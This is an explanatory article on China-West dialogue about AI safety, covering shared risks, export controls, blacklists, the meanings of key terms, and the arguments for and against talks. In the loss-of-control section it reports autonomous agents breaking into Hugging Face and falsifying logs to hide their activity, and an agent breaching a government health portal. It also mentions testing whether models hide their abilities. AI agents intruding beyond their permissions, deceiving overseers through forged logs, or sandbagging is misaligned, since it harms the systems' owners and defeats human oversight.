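# Dialogue between China and Western governments on AI safety

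## The two sides, the risks they share and the kinds of talks

Dialogue between China and Western governments on AI safety consists of official and unofficial talks about how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. China and the United States matter most because their companies and laboratories build most frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. American developers are ahead, though analysts dispute by how much. Britain, the European Union and other Western governments take part by regulating AI, testing models and hosting summits. There was little official contact until 2026, when the American and Chinese governments set up an AI dialogue and agreed on a channel for warning each other of incidents, even as the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips.

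### The shared risks

Rivals have reason to cooperate on a technology when it poses risks that no single country can manage. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) lists this motive first and gives the example of the agreement between the American and Chinese governments to fight money laundering through cryptocurrency. AI adds at least three such risks.

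Loss of control means an AI system acting outside human direction in a way that people cannot readily stop. This happened on a small scale in the summer of 2026. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Australia's government later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Such an agent can cross a border through any network connection. The government of the country where it started can contact the developer, get the logs and have the agent shut down. The government whose hospital or ministry it has entered may see the damage first but can do none of this without help. Neither the United States nor China can use its own rules to make the other's laboratories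 train their models carefully.

Misuse is a person's deliberate use of a model to do harm, and officials worry most about cyberattacks and biological weapons. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said the talks could cover the spread of both capabilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Chinese Foreign Minister Wang Yi said after the September summit that the two presidents had agreed to work together to prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Neither country can prevent misuse alone, because attackers can use models from abroad. Even if every American model refused to help design a pathogen, a Chinese model might help, and an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download,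 stays in circulation even if its developer regrets releasing it. The pathogen would spread in both countries whichever model had helped to make it. But the shared interest in preventing misuse is clearer when the attackers are criminals or terrorists than when they are the two states themselves. Bessent has also said that "dangerous" Chinese models are being used in cyberattacks and that the American lead in AI is the best defence against them, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

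Military accidents are another shared risk. An AI system might misread a radar track or fire without an order, and the other side might respond to what it believes is an attack. One government's restraint does not remove this danger, which also depends on the other military's systems and on how each side interprets the other's actions. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, told VOA that incidents are either accidents during AI research or deliberate attacks using AI. The affected country may be unable to tell which has happened, so an accident, such as a runaway agent in a power grid, could become a military crisis. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans would keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi reached a wider understanding about military AI in November 2026, though Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and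 Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how it will work.

On paper, China and the United States see many AI risks alike. Both signed the Bletchley Declaration at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, which acknowledged potential catastrophic harm from misuse or loss of control. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 44 government and company documents from the two countries in their original languages, and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. But the strong matches included ordinary matters, such as how much a user can learn about a system, and the researchers collected the documents in April 2024, before Trump revoked the Biden executive order that supplied much of the American material. The findings show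 that the two countries had a common vocabulary for AI risks, but not whether their governments now rank the catastrophic ones alike.

### Who would do the talking

An institution that can sign an agreement can seldom make developers comply with it. The table shows what each of the main institutions could bring to an agreement.

| Body | Can commit to | Cannot commit to |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese foreign ministry | Meetings, agreed texts, passing on warnings | Rules for Chinese developers |
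| Cyberspace Administration of China | Rules for AI services that the Chinese public uses | Foreign policy, military systems |
| Chinese science and industry ministries | Research funding, ethics rules, industrial standards | A position for the whole government |
| State-linked laboratories | Joint papers, tests of their own models | Anything on behalf of a ministry |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | Expert exchanges, a Chinese presence abroad | Compulsory testing of a company's model |
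| White House | Deals between leaders, orders to federal agencies | New law, or the policy of the next president |
| US Treasury | Dialogue with Chinese counterparts, financial sanctions | Chip licences, model tests |
| US State Department | Diplomatic texts and channels | Rules for American developers |
| US Commerce Department | Chip licences, technical work through its testing centre | Military conduct |
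| US and British testing institutes | Test methods, findings, staff time | A ban on a model's release |
| EU AI Office | Enforcement of EU law on general-purpose models, Chinese ones included | Defence, or member states' foreign policy |

The Cyberspace Administration is both a Communist Party office and a state agency, and its website gives both names. This status gives it domestic influence that a Western regulator lacks, but the foreign ministry answers reporters' questions about the dialogue on China's behalf.

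The China AI Safety and Development Association is harder to classify. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, leading Chinese institutions launched it at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 and framed it as China's counterpart to an AI safety institute, a government-backed body that tests advanced models. It grew out of a network of people more than a ministry. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces it to a small group of Chinese scientists who began to worry about AI in the late 2010s. Carnegie says the association has raised several people to prominence, including Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister; Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science; and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. People like these can take an idea to the leadership but cannot promise that the leadership will act on it.

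The Treasury is an odd participant on the American side, because it is a finance ministry with no laboratory and no authority over AI developers. Bessent nonetheless announced the new dialogue in a November speech and said he expected the two countries to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, as quoted in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The American body with the expertise to run such tests is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, which also restricts chip sales to China. Britain's equivalent, the AI Security Institute, belongs to its science ministry. Both bodies depend largely on developers' consent to see a model before release.

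The seating at the Shenzhen summit in November 2026 gives some idea of which officials have influence. UDN's *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識*, a Taiwanese report, puts the heads of State, Treasury and Commerce beside Trump, along with the trade representative, the ambassador and two White House aides. It puts senior Party figures, a vice premier, and the heads of the foreign and finance ministries and the planning commission beside Xi. The list may be incomplete, but it includes nobody from the bodies that would have to carry out most promises about testing, incident reports or weapons: the Cyberspace Administration, China's science and industry ministries, and both countries' defence ministries.

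### Tracks, coordination and collaboration

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. In Track 1, officials speak for their governments, as American and Chinese officials did about AI in Geneva in May 2024. Because they can commit their side, they say little that their governments have not approved. Track 2 is dialogue between people outside government. Siddiqui and colleagues give the example of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists that produced a statement in Beijing proposing "red lines" against AI systems that copy themselves autonomously or deceive regulators. In Track 1.5, officials attend in a private capacity alongside outside experts and can try out an idea without presenting it as their government's position. The Pacific Forum, a research institute in Honolulu, ran Track 1.5 talks on nuclear weapons with a Chinese partner during the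 2000s and 2010s.

The labels are used more loosely in practice than their definitions suggest. Siddiqui and colleagues count Henry Kissinger's 2023 conversation with Xi as Track 2 because Kissinger held no office, although Xi was China's head of state. A Chinese "non-official" such as Fu Ying may also be closer to her government than an American professor is to his.

A second distinction concerns what the parties do after they talk. Bucknall and colleagues define coordination as acknowledging shared views, or pursuing a common goal independently and in parallel, and collaboration as pursuing the goal jointly. Cooperation covers both. They count the Seoul Ministerial Statement of 2024 as coordination. In it, 27 countries and the EU affirmed a shared intent to guide AI towards good uses but set up no joint effort to do so. A joint testing exercise by the American and British institutes was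 collaboration. By this standard, the 2024 nuclear understanding is also coordination, because each government keeps its own humans in charge of its own weapons and neither has to show the other anything. Collaboration requires more of the parties, because people who work on the same model or test learn things about each other's technology.

### Two terms that can hide a disagreement

English separates safety, protection against accidents and faults, from security, protection against an adversary. Chinese has one word for both, *anquan* (安全), as the Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) explains in commenting on the British government's decision to rename its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. That change almost disappears in Chinese translation. Translators producing official English versions of Chinese documents have to choose between the two words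 each time. The *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)* from TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, has "safety" in its title and "common, comprehensive, cooperative, and sustainable security" in its first principle. The Chinese concept also covers political content. According to *Translation Snapshot*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Chinese safety and security standards for generative AI reflect the leadership's concern about output that the Communist Party finds objectionable.

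The Chinese word *anquan* can mean safety or security, so the two sides can understand the same statement differently. In the Chinese government's published summary of the Shenzhen meeting, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), Xi called on both countries to guard against "人工智能安全风险", the *anquan* risks of AI. Xinhua's official English version, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), translates this as "safety risks", while Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), which also credits Xinhua, uses "security risks". An American official who accepts "safety risks" has agreed to discuss models that malfunction or escape. A Chinese official reading the original can fairly say that the two sides also agreed to discuss hostile foreign models and content that threatens the state.

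The term "super intelligence", or SI, can also confuse readers because it has two meanings. In technical writing, superintelligence means AI that far surpasses human ability, but since September 2026 the Trump administration has used the term for artificial intelligence in general. The White House said that Trump and Xi had agreed to use it, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry was more cautious, saying that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and it has kept using its own. So the White House fact sheet quoted in CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* calls the new forum the "US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

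Unclear terms do more harm in an obligation than in the name of a meeting. Bessent said the military understanding was that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". If SI means all AI, the promise would cover targeting software already in use, but if it means only machines that surpass people, it may cover nothing that either military has. *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事* (張, 2026) reports that Trump told NBC he and Xi both favoured at least minimal limits on super intelligence but, when asked what "minimal" meant, said they had not discussed definitions. Such vagueness can be deliberate. *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) compares the two governments' accounts of their May summit, finds that they meant different things by "strategic stability", and calls the result "a mutually useful ambiguity". The ambiguity helps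 leaders announce an agreement, but it is less useful to the officials who must later decide whether the agreement covers a particular event.

### Present contact

Contact is limited, and how much there is depends on who is meeting. Scientists have the most. American and Chinese researchers write more papers together than those of any other two countries, and China has been the largest foreign source of co-authors for American work on AI safety since 2017, according to Bucknall and colleagues, whose figures leave out 2023 and 2024 as incomplete. Most American safety papers, however, have no foreign co-author. Companies have some contact, much of it older than the present rivalry. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in Beijing in 1998, and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI joined the voluntary safety pledges that companies made at the Seoul summit in 2024. Governments have the least contact.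 They held one dedicated meeting on AI in 2024, and the dialogue and incident channel of 2026 are too new to have a record. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said the September summit's limited results may already be close to the most the relationship can bear, VOA reported.

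## What restricts contact

Rules on chips, money, visas, software and information reduce contact on AI safety because researchers and officials need some of these things to work together. No general American or Chinese law forbids a conversation about the subject. Governments intend some of the reduction in contact, as when they block chip sales that would supply the Chinese military. The rest is a side effect, as when a university lawyer who is unsure what a rule covers advises a professor to drop a Chinese partner.

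### Chips and rented computing power

Since 7 October 2022 American companies have needed a government licence to sell China the chips that train the largest AI models, or the machines that make such chips. The controls also required American citizens and permanent residents to get a licence before helping certain Chinese factories produce advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, tightened the rules in October 2023 and described the chips as "critical for military advantage". It tightened them again in December 2024 and blacklisted 140 organisations, according to *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024). But in January 2026 the Trump administration began to judge licences for Nvidia's powerful H200 chip case by case instead of presuming refusal, according to Just Security's *The Case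 for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*.

None of this clearly stopped Chinese companies from renting chips abroad. The 2023 rule covered chips shipped to a third country "for an entity" headquartered in China but left unclear whether that included renting out the chips' computing power, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had advised that its regulations did not cover selling computing capacity, because the customer receives no goods, software or technology. Operators built data centres across Southeast Asia to meet the demand.

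The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved to close this gap on 16 November 2026. Its rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a supplier of advanced chips to a data centre in any country to get a licence if it knows that the centre will give a Chinese company access to a large amount of computing power. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), or about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A data centre that starts offering such access later needs a licence too, and one that already offered it has 90 days to get one. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high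 risk of diversion. American-owned buyers there are exempt if they meet reporting requirements.

BIS argues that rented computing power could train models that help China develop weapons of mass destruction, conduct cyber-espionage or spread disinformation. It exempted recommendation systems for online shops and social media, which fits a security purpose better than a wish to hold back Chinese business in general. But the limit applies to all Chinese companies, even those without military ties. China's commerce ministry accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security and threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

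The rule stops very little contact between scientists, who don't need 750 chips to meet or run a small test. Its effect on official talks is harder to judge. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen days later and, by China's account, promised more cooperation on AI. But the same American officials now manage both the restrictions and the contact. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the rule's text to the Treasury and the National Security Council, and the Treasury secretary announced the AI dialogue. Concern for the relationship may also have delayed enforcement. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had held back restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia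 chips to China, to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

### Blacklists

The Entity List, kept by the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive goods, software or technology under American export rules. BIS refuses these licences by default, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*. To list an organisation, BIS needs only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that the organisation poses a significant risk to American security or foreign policy. BIS added Zhipu AI in January 2025, eight months after the company signed the Seoul safety pledges, because it judged that Zhipu's research was helping to modernise the Chinese military. The Beijing Academy of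 Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit laboratory that had hosted scientists' talks on AI safety, was added in March 2025.

A listing restricts what others may send to an organisation. It does not forbid anyone to talk to the organisation, cite its papers or download its published models, but caution can lead people to avoid contact that is still legal. In May 2019 the IEEE, an international engineers' association, barred employees of the newly listed company Huawei from reviewing papers for its journals. It lifted the ban within days, after the Commerce Department clarified the rules. A Just Security article proposes that BIS list DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, three leading Chinese developers, with an exemption for talks on AI safety so that the listing does not cut them off by accident.

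Diplomacy also influences who goes on the list. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that an interagency panel approved the listing of DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. On 23 November 2026, four days after the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department moved to list Megaspeed and Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba (The Business Times, *US blacklists Alibaba-owned company in setback to AI ambitions*). BIS cited a risk that the companies would divert chips but described no specific violation by Apex, according to Global Times' *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary*, and Alibaba denies that there was one. The Pentagon keeps a separate list of companies it accuses of supporting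 the Chinese military. Alibaba challenged its inclusion on that list, and in October a federal judge blocked some of the restrictions. A Western laboratory choosing a Chinese partner has to guess the outcome of both the security findings and the diplomacy.

### Visas, grants and the NASA precedent

A US presidential proclamation of May 2020 barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support "military-civil fusion", Beijing's policy of sharing technology between civilian and military users. Its stated reason was that Beijing used some postgraduates to collect technology for its armed forces. By that September the State Department had revoked more than 1,000 visas. The US government does not publish its list of institutions, so applicants cannot check it in advance. The restriction depends on a person's institution rather than the subject of the visit, so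 it can exclude someone coming to discuss how to prevent accidents.

US research-security rules require applicants for federal grants to disclose their foreign funding and positions, and bar agencies from funding members of foreign recruitment programmes that Congress classes as malign. The United States and China renewed their 1979 science agreement in December 2024 but confined it to basic research and left out AI. A federal agency that wanted a joint AI safety project with China would therefore have no ready framework for one.

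Congress has tried a ban in one field, space. Since 2011 the Wolf Amendment has forbidden NASA to spend money on bilateral activity with China or Chinese-owned companies. NASA can get an exception by certifying in advance, after consulting the FBI, that an exchange will not leak sensitive technology or involve officials implicated in human rights abuses. Frank Wolf, the Virginia congressman behind the law, argued that cooperation would help the Chinese military, which runs much of the country's space programme, and reward a government that persecuted religious believers.

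NASA's staff at first applied the law more strictly than Wolf intended. In 2013 they turned Chinese astronomers away from a conference on distant planets. Several American scientists announced a boycott, Wolf wrote that his law did not cover multilateral meetings, and NASA reversed its decision. Some contact on safety continued, and in 2021 the two space agencies exchanged orbital data so that their Mars probes would not collide. China has meanwhile built its own space station and brought back samples from the far side of the Moon. It might have advanced faster with NASA's help, so these achievements do not prove that the law failed.

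The law affects AI talks more directly because it also covers the White House science office. In 2011, the office still joined talks on innovation with Chinese officials. The Justice Department held that Congress could not constitutionally stop the president's staff from conducting diplomacy. But the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that the science office had broken the law by spending about $3,500 on the talks. A similar ban on AI dialogue would reopen that dispute.

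### American models and the distillation dispute

American companies decide who may use their models, and OpenAI and Anthropic refuse customers in China. OpenAI blocked Chinese developers in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to companies anywhere in which Chinese firms hold a majority stake. Export law plays a smaller part. The Biden administration wrote an export control on the weights of advanced closed models, meaning the trained parameters that developers keep private, but the Bureau of Industry and Security never enforced it. The November 2026 rule removed it, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains.

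American companies accuse Chinese developers of evading these bans to practise distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to get around its restrictions. The White House made the same accusation in an April memo, described in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency named six companies and said that the Chinese government probably knew, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

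The American case against distillation is partly about security. Just Security argues that a distilled model can keep dangerous abilities while losing the original's safeguards, and cites dozens of Chinese military contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models. China's commerce ministry replied that distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and accused Washington of applying a double standard (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). The foreign ministry also rejected the claims but called for more cooperation (Broadband Breakfast, *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation*, 2026).

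China's commerce ministry is right that distillation is often legitimate, and Just Security agrees. But the accusation concerns fake accounts and disguised routes, and Stan (2026) notes in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* that the foreign ministry did not address the allegations against any of the six companies. On the American side, Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the firms they accuse, and outsiders can hardly measure how much a Chinese model gained from distillation. So there is a stronger public case that the Chinese companies broke the terms of use than that China's progress depends on distillation.

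The dispute did not stop Trump and Xi from agreeing on an AI dialogue later in September, but it probably does more harm to researchers. Anthropic looks for distillation by analysing patterns in its traffic, and a Chinese safety tester who sends a model thousands of automated questions could produce similar patterns. The US government is urging American developers to detect and block such traffic, so they have little reason to make an exception for that tester.

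### Chinese limits

Beijing publishes fewer rules restricting contact and leaves more to officials' discretion. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities were advising leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs not to visit the United States. The authorities reportedly feared that travellers would reveal secrets, or that Washington would have them detained as bargaining chips. Many in China believe Washington did this with a Huawei executive whom Canada arrested in 2018. According to the Journal, the advice was not a ban, but those who travelled anyway had to report their plans beforehand and brief officials on their return. Such advice is hard for outsiders to measure because scientists who decline invitations need not say why.

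China's state secrets law requires people whose work involves secrets to get permission before leaving the country. A revision in force since May 2024 added protection for "work secrets", sensitive official information that falls short of a state secret. The counter-espionage law, revised in 2023, covers documents and data that bear on "national security and interests", which is broad enough that it could make an employee hesitate to describe an unpublished model fault to a foreigner. These laws have the same basic purpose as Washington's, to keep foreign intelligence services away from sensitive technology. Because the Chinese laws are vague, an institute that cannot tell what is secret has reason to share less than they allow.

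A Chinese organisation needs a government security assessment before it sends "important data" abroad. This official category covers data that could endanger national security or the economy if it leaked. Since March 2024, data from academic cooperation has been exempt if it contains no personal information or important data. Selling or transferring certain AI technologies abroad requires a separate licence.

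Staff at Chinese state universities and institutes generally need their employer's approval for official trips abroad. International conferences in China also need official approval. A foreign non-profit that wants to run an event in mainland China has to register with the police or find a Chinese partner to file the paperwork. These procedures exist to let officials screen foreign influence, but they also give several offices the power to delay a harmless workshop.

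China also suspends talks in protest over other issues. After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, Beijing cancelled three sets of military talks and suspended cooperation in five other areas, including climate change and drugs. In July 2024 it halted talks on arms control and nuclear non-proliferation, which had begun only the previous November, because of American arms sales to Taiwan. The foreign ministry said the sales had ruined the political conditions for the talks. Suspending talks lets Beijing penalise Washington without using force. This works only if Washington values the talks, so the more a channel matters to the Americans, the more useful it is to suspend. But other contact can continue during a suspension. Four months after the arms-control talks stopped, Xi and Biden still reached their understanding on AI and nuclear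 weapons.

### A joint test, check by check

Suppose a researcher at an American university wants to work with a laboratory in Shanghai to test whether a model hides its abilities during evaluations. They would face the checks in roughly this order.

1. The university looks for the laboratory on the Entity List. If it is there, the two sides can discuss published work, but the American may need a licence to send unpublished code or technical data. The project would probably stop here, because BIS presumes a refusal. If the laboratory is not listed, the project goes on.
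2. The university asks who is paying. NASA money would stop the project unless the agency certified it to Congress. Another federal agency would want the partnership disclosed and could object. Private money avoids most of this.
3. The partners choose a model. A closed American model stops the project unless its developer makes an exception for the Shanghai staff. A Chinese open-weight model passes, since American export rules generally leave published software alone.
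4. They find chips. A server with eight H100s has about 1 per cent of the computing power at which the November rule applies, so renting one outside China passes unless the laboratory or its parent company already rents close to the limit. Shipping the server to Shanghai would need a licence.
5. Both sides review the test itself. American rules exempt basic research that the partners mean to publish, and a test for hidden abilities can qualify. A test of whether the model helps to design a pathogen might stop here, because the questions and answers could themselves be dangerous.
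6. The laboratory seeks approval in China. Its managers have to decide whether the unpublished details are secret, whether the test records contain restricted data and whether a ministry should know. A project that has passed every American check is most likely to stop here, since an official who says no risks less than one who says yes.
7. Someone applies for a visa. A refusal, or Chinese advice against the trip, would stop the visit but not the project, because the partners can meet online or in a third country.
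8. The political calendar intervenes. If Washington approves a large arms sale to Taiwan during the project, the laboratory may postpone the work without waiting for an order.

A British researcher would not be subject to American grant and visa rules but would still face Britain's export controls and every Chinese check. American export rules would still apply to any controlled chips or software the researcher used.

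The stops at the first, third and fifth checks each protect something specific: technology that could help the Chinese military, a company's model, or instructions for a weapon. The stop at the sixth is due more to caution, and clearer rules on both sides could reduce it without giving up those protections. For now, the test most likely to pass the checks is a privately funded, publishable test of an open-weight Chinese model, run over the internet. It would not cover either country's closed models, including the most capable American ones.

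## The arguments for and against more dialogue

Easing those restrictions makes sense only if more contact would leave both countries safer. Advocates of dialogue argue that it would in four steps: some AI risks cross borders, each government misjudges the other, this misjudgement makes both race faster, and talking can correct it with acceptable drawbacks. Most of the objections concern the last step, but the other steps are also weaker than they look.

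### The case for dialogue

Both governments publicly accept that some AI risks cross borders. Bessent said in November that the new dialogue would guard against shared risks, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects similar warnings from experts in both countries. Computer scientists at Peking University wrote that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, would by default be catastrophic. Four American senators warned that terrorists or foreign adversaries could use powerful models to cause widespread harm. But Wasil and Durgin searched for statements acknowledging extreme risks, so their collection cannot show how common such views are in either country.

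Even a risk that crosses borders may not call for talks. *America First*, a newsletter essay, points out that the case for coordinating with China assumes that China might otherwise overtake the United States. It argues that only one country can produce a frontier model, and asks whether the United States could slow down alone. If so, the United States could use its own rules to address the danger of a runaway frontier model, and China would need talks more than the United States would. The argument is weaker for misuse, because a criminal may not need the best model.

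The second premise is that each side misjudges the other. An article in Fortune (2026) warns that when communication breaks down, a government may overestimate the threat from its rival and set off a spiral of escalation. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report by the Center for American Progress, a Washington research organisation close to the Democratic Party, contains a possible example. Around the start of September 2026, China's state television asked in a post why Washington, before investigating and auditing American companies, wanted China to restrict its models. The Center says that the Trump administration was by then running a secret licensing system for American frontier models, had kept two of Anthropic's models off the market for weeks, and had exempted Chinese open-weight models. If so, the post had the situation nearly backwards. But the broadcaster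 may have known this and wanted to score a rhetorical point, and Washington could correct the mistake without a meeting by publishing its rules.

Some of the mistrust is well founded. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press that both countries want to make sure the other "cannot establish a tech chokepoint over them", as the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports. If each side is right about the other's aim, more dialogue will confirm their fears.

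The Cold War gives some support to the idea that misjudging a rival speeds up a race. In the late 1950s many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, which added to the pressure to build. By September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, American intelligence agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. That correction came from satellites rather than diplomacy, and the United States still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In AI, American companies compete with each other as well as with China, and better information about Beijing would not reduce the pressure from domestic competition.

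The fourth premise has a better precedent. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Bucknall and colleagues explain that both countries gained from preventing an accident, and that the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing sensitive weapons information. Helen Toner, who heads the research centre CSET, suggests something similar for AI. The Center for American Progress quotes her as saying that a "huge way to influence China" is to show honestly what American developers are observing. The Center proposes that American officials brief their Chinese counterparts on the Hugging Face attack and take questions.

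The Center also argues that such talks require self-interest rather than trust. The Communist Party wants above all to stay in power, and a rogue AI that caused chaos across China could threaten its rule. The Center thinks Chinese leaders probably worry more about a reckless American lab than a Chinese one, which would give them a reason to ask how Washington supervises its companies. This is plausible, but it is an American inference about what Chinese leaders fear.

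### Objections and replies

The most direct objection is that talks leak know-how. In Senate testimony, Chhabra (2025) said that Chinese laboratories use distillation to extract American trade secrets and "stay right on our heels". More contact could give them another way to obtain such secrets. Bucknall and colleagues warn that safety research with a rival can make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival more than its partner, expose secrets, or let someone plant a hidden weakness in shared software. They give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to guide its training. Researchers developed it partly as a safety technique, but it also improved the models' performance.

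The Center for American Progress replies that methods for aligning and controlling models give no long-term competitive advantage, so both countries should publish them. It adds that American publication could be worthwhile even if China published nothing, since Chinese developers might build the methods into open-weight models used worldwide. Human feedback is evidence against the first claim, because that alignment method helped developers sell better products. But the objection applies mainly to joint technical work, since an official can warn another government about a runaway agent without explaining how it was trained.

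Critics also fear that talks give the side that is behind time to catch up. If the United States slows down during a long negotiation and China does not, the American lead shrinks even if the two sides never sign anything. The simplest reply is that only a limit on development slows laboratories, not a meeting, and a limit that both sides obey need not change the gap between them. According to an article in Lawfare, an American website on law and national security, a truce makes more sense the closer a contest for powerful military technology is, because the balance of power survives if both countries obtain the technology at about the same time. This argument will not persuade anyone who thinks that the United States is well ahead and can stay there.

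Some who favour diplomacy want to lengthen the American lead in AI first. Fist, Khan and colleagues argue in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that a longer lead would give the United States more time to manage risks and more leverage in negotiations. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in staying ahead of Chinese rivals, has called for measures to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It says that a lead of that size by 2028 would also help efforts to engage Chinese experts on safety. The leverage argument depends on how China reacts, because a government that expects to fall further behind may negotiate or may instead spend more on catching up.

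A third worry is legitimacy, which was also part of Frank Wolf's case against NASA's contact with China. Because *anquan*, the Chinese word for safety, also covers political content, a vague joint statement in favour of "AI safety" could look like foreign approval of censorship. The remedy is to keep the agenda narrow. *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal*, which the writer of the newsletter Sinocism says he drafted with an AI model, would limit talks to dangers that neither country can fully protect itself against alone, such as accidental nuclear escalation. It says that the two governments do not need to share a political system for this. A working group on AI would also add little to the standing that Xi gained from three meetings with Trump by November 2026.

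The objection about promises that nobody can check is harder to answer. Governments can count missile silos by satellite, but they cannot tell from satellite images what a data centre is computing. If two governments promise to limit training and only one keeps the promise, that one ends up worse off than if it had promised nothing. Fist and colleagues want governments to speed up work on verification technology so that "mutually distrustful parties" can make agreements. Until such methods exist, the objection is a good reason not to rely on a limit to training, but it is a poor reason to refuse all talks, because some promises need little checking. For example, a government that is warned about a dangerous agent can search its own networks for it. Inspections would also need the consent of the inspected country, so governments would have to talk before inspections could begin.

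The evidence is mixed on whether talks weaken support for chip controls. Trump's explanation for the delay in restricting Megaspeed suggests that diplomacy can slow enforcement. But he was protecting the whole relationship, including trade, and his administration still issued the November rule on rented computing power. Advocates of talks disagree about the controls. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby wants serious talks on safety and thinks the controls have failed, according to The Wire China's *Sebastian Mallaby on Why the U.S. and China Need to Talk Seriously* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants both talks and controls.

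Chinese negotiators could still use the talks to press for access to chips. The state television post said the two countries should first distinguish "a genuine security threat" from "merely technological competition". The Center for American Progress recommends starting from this distinction, which would help keep commercial disputes out of talks about loss of control. But a Chinese official could also use it to argue that chip controls are a matter of competition and that Washington should therefore drop them.

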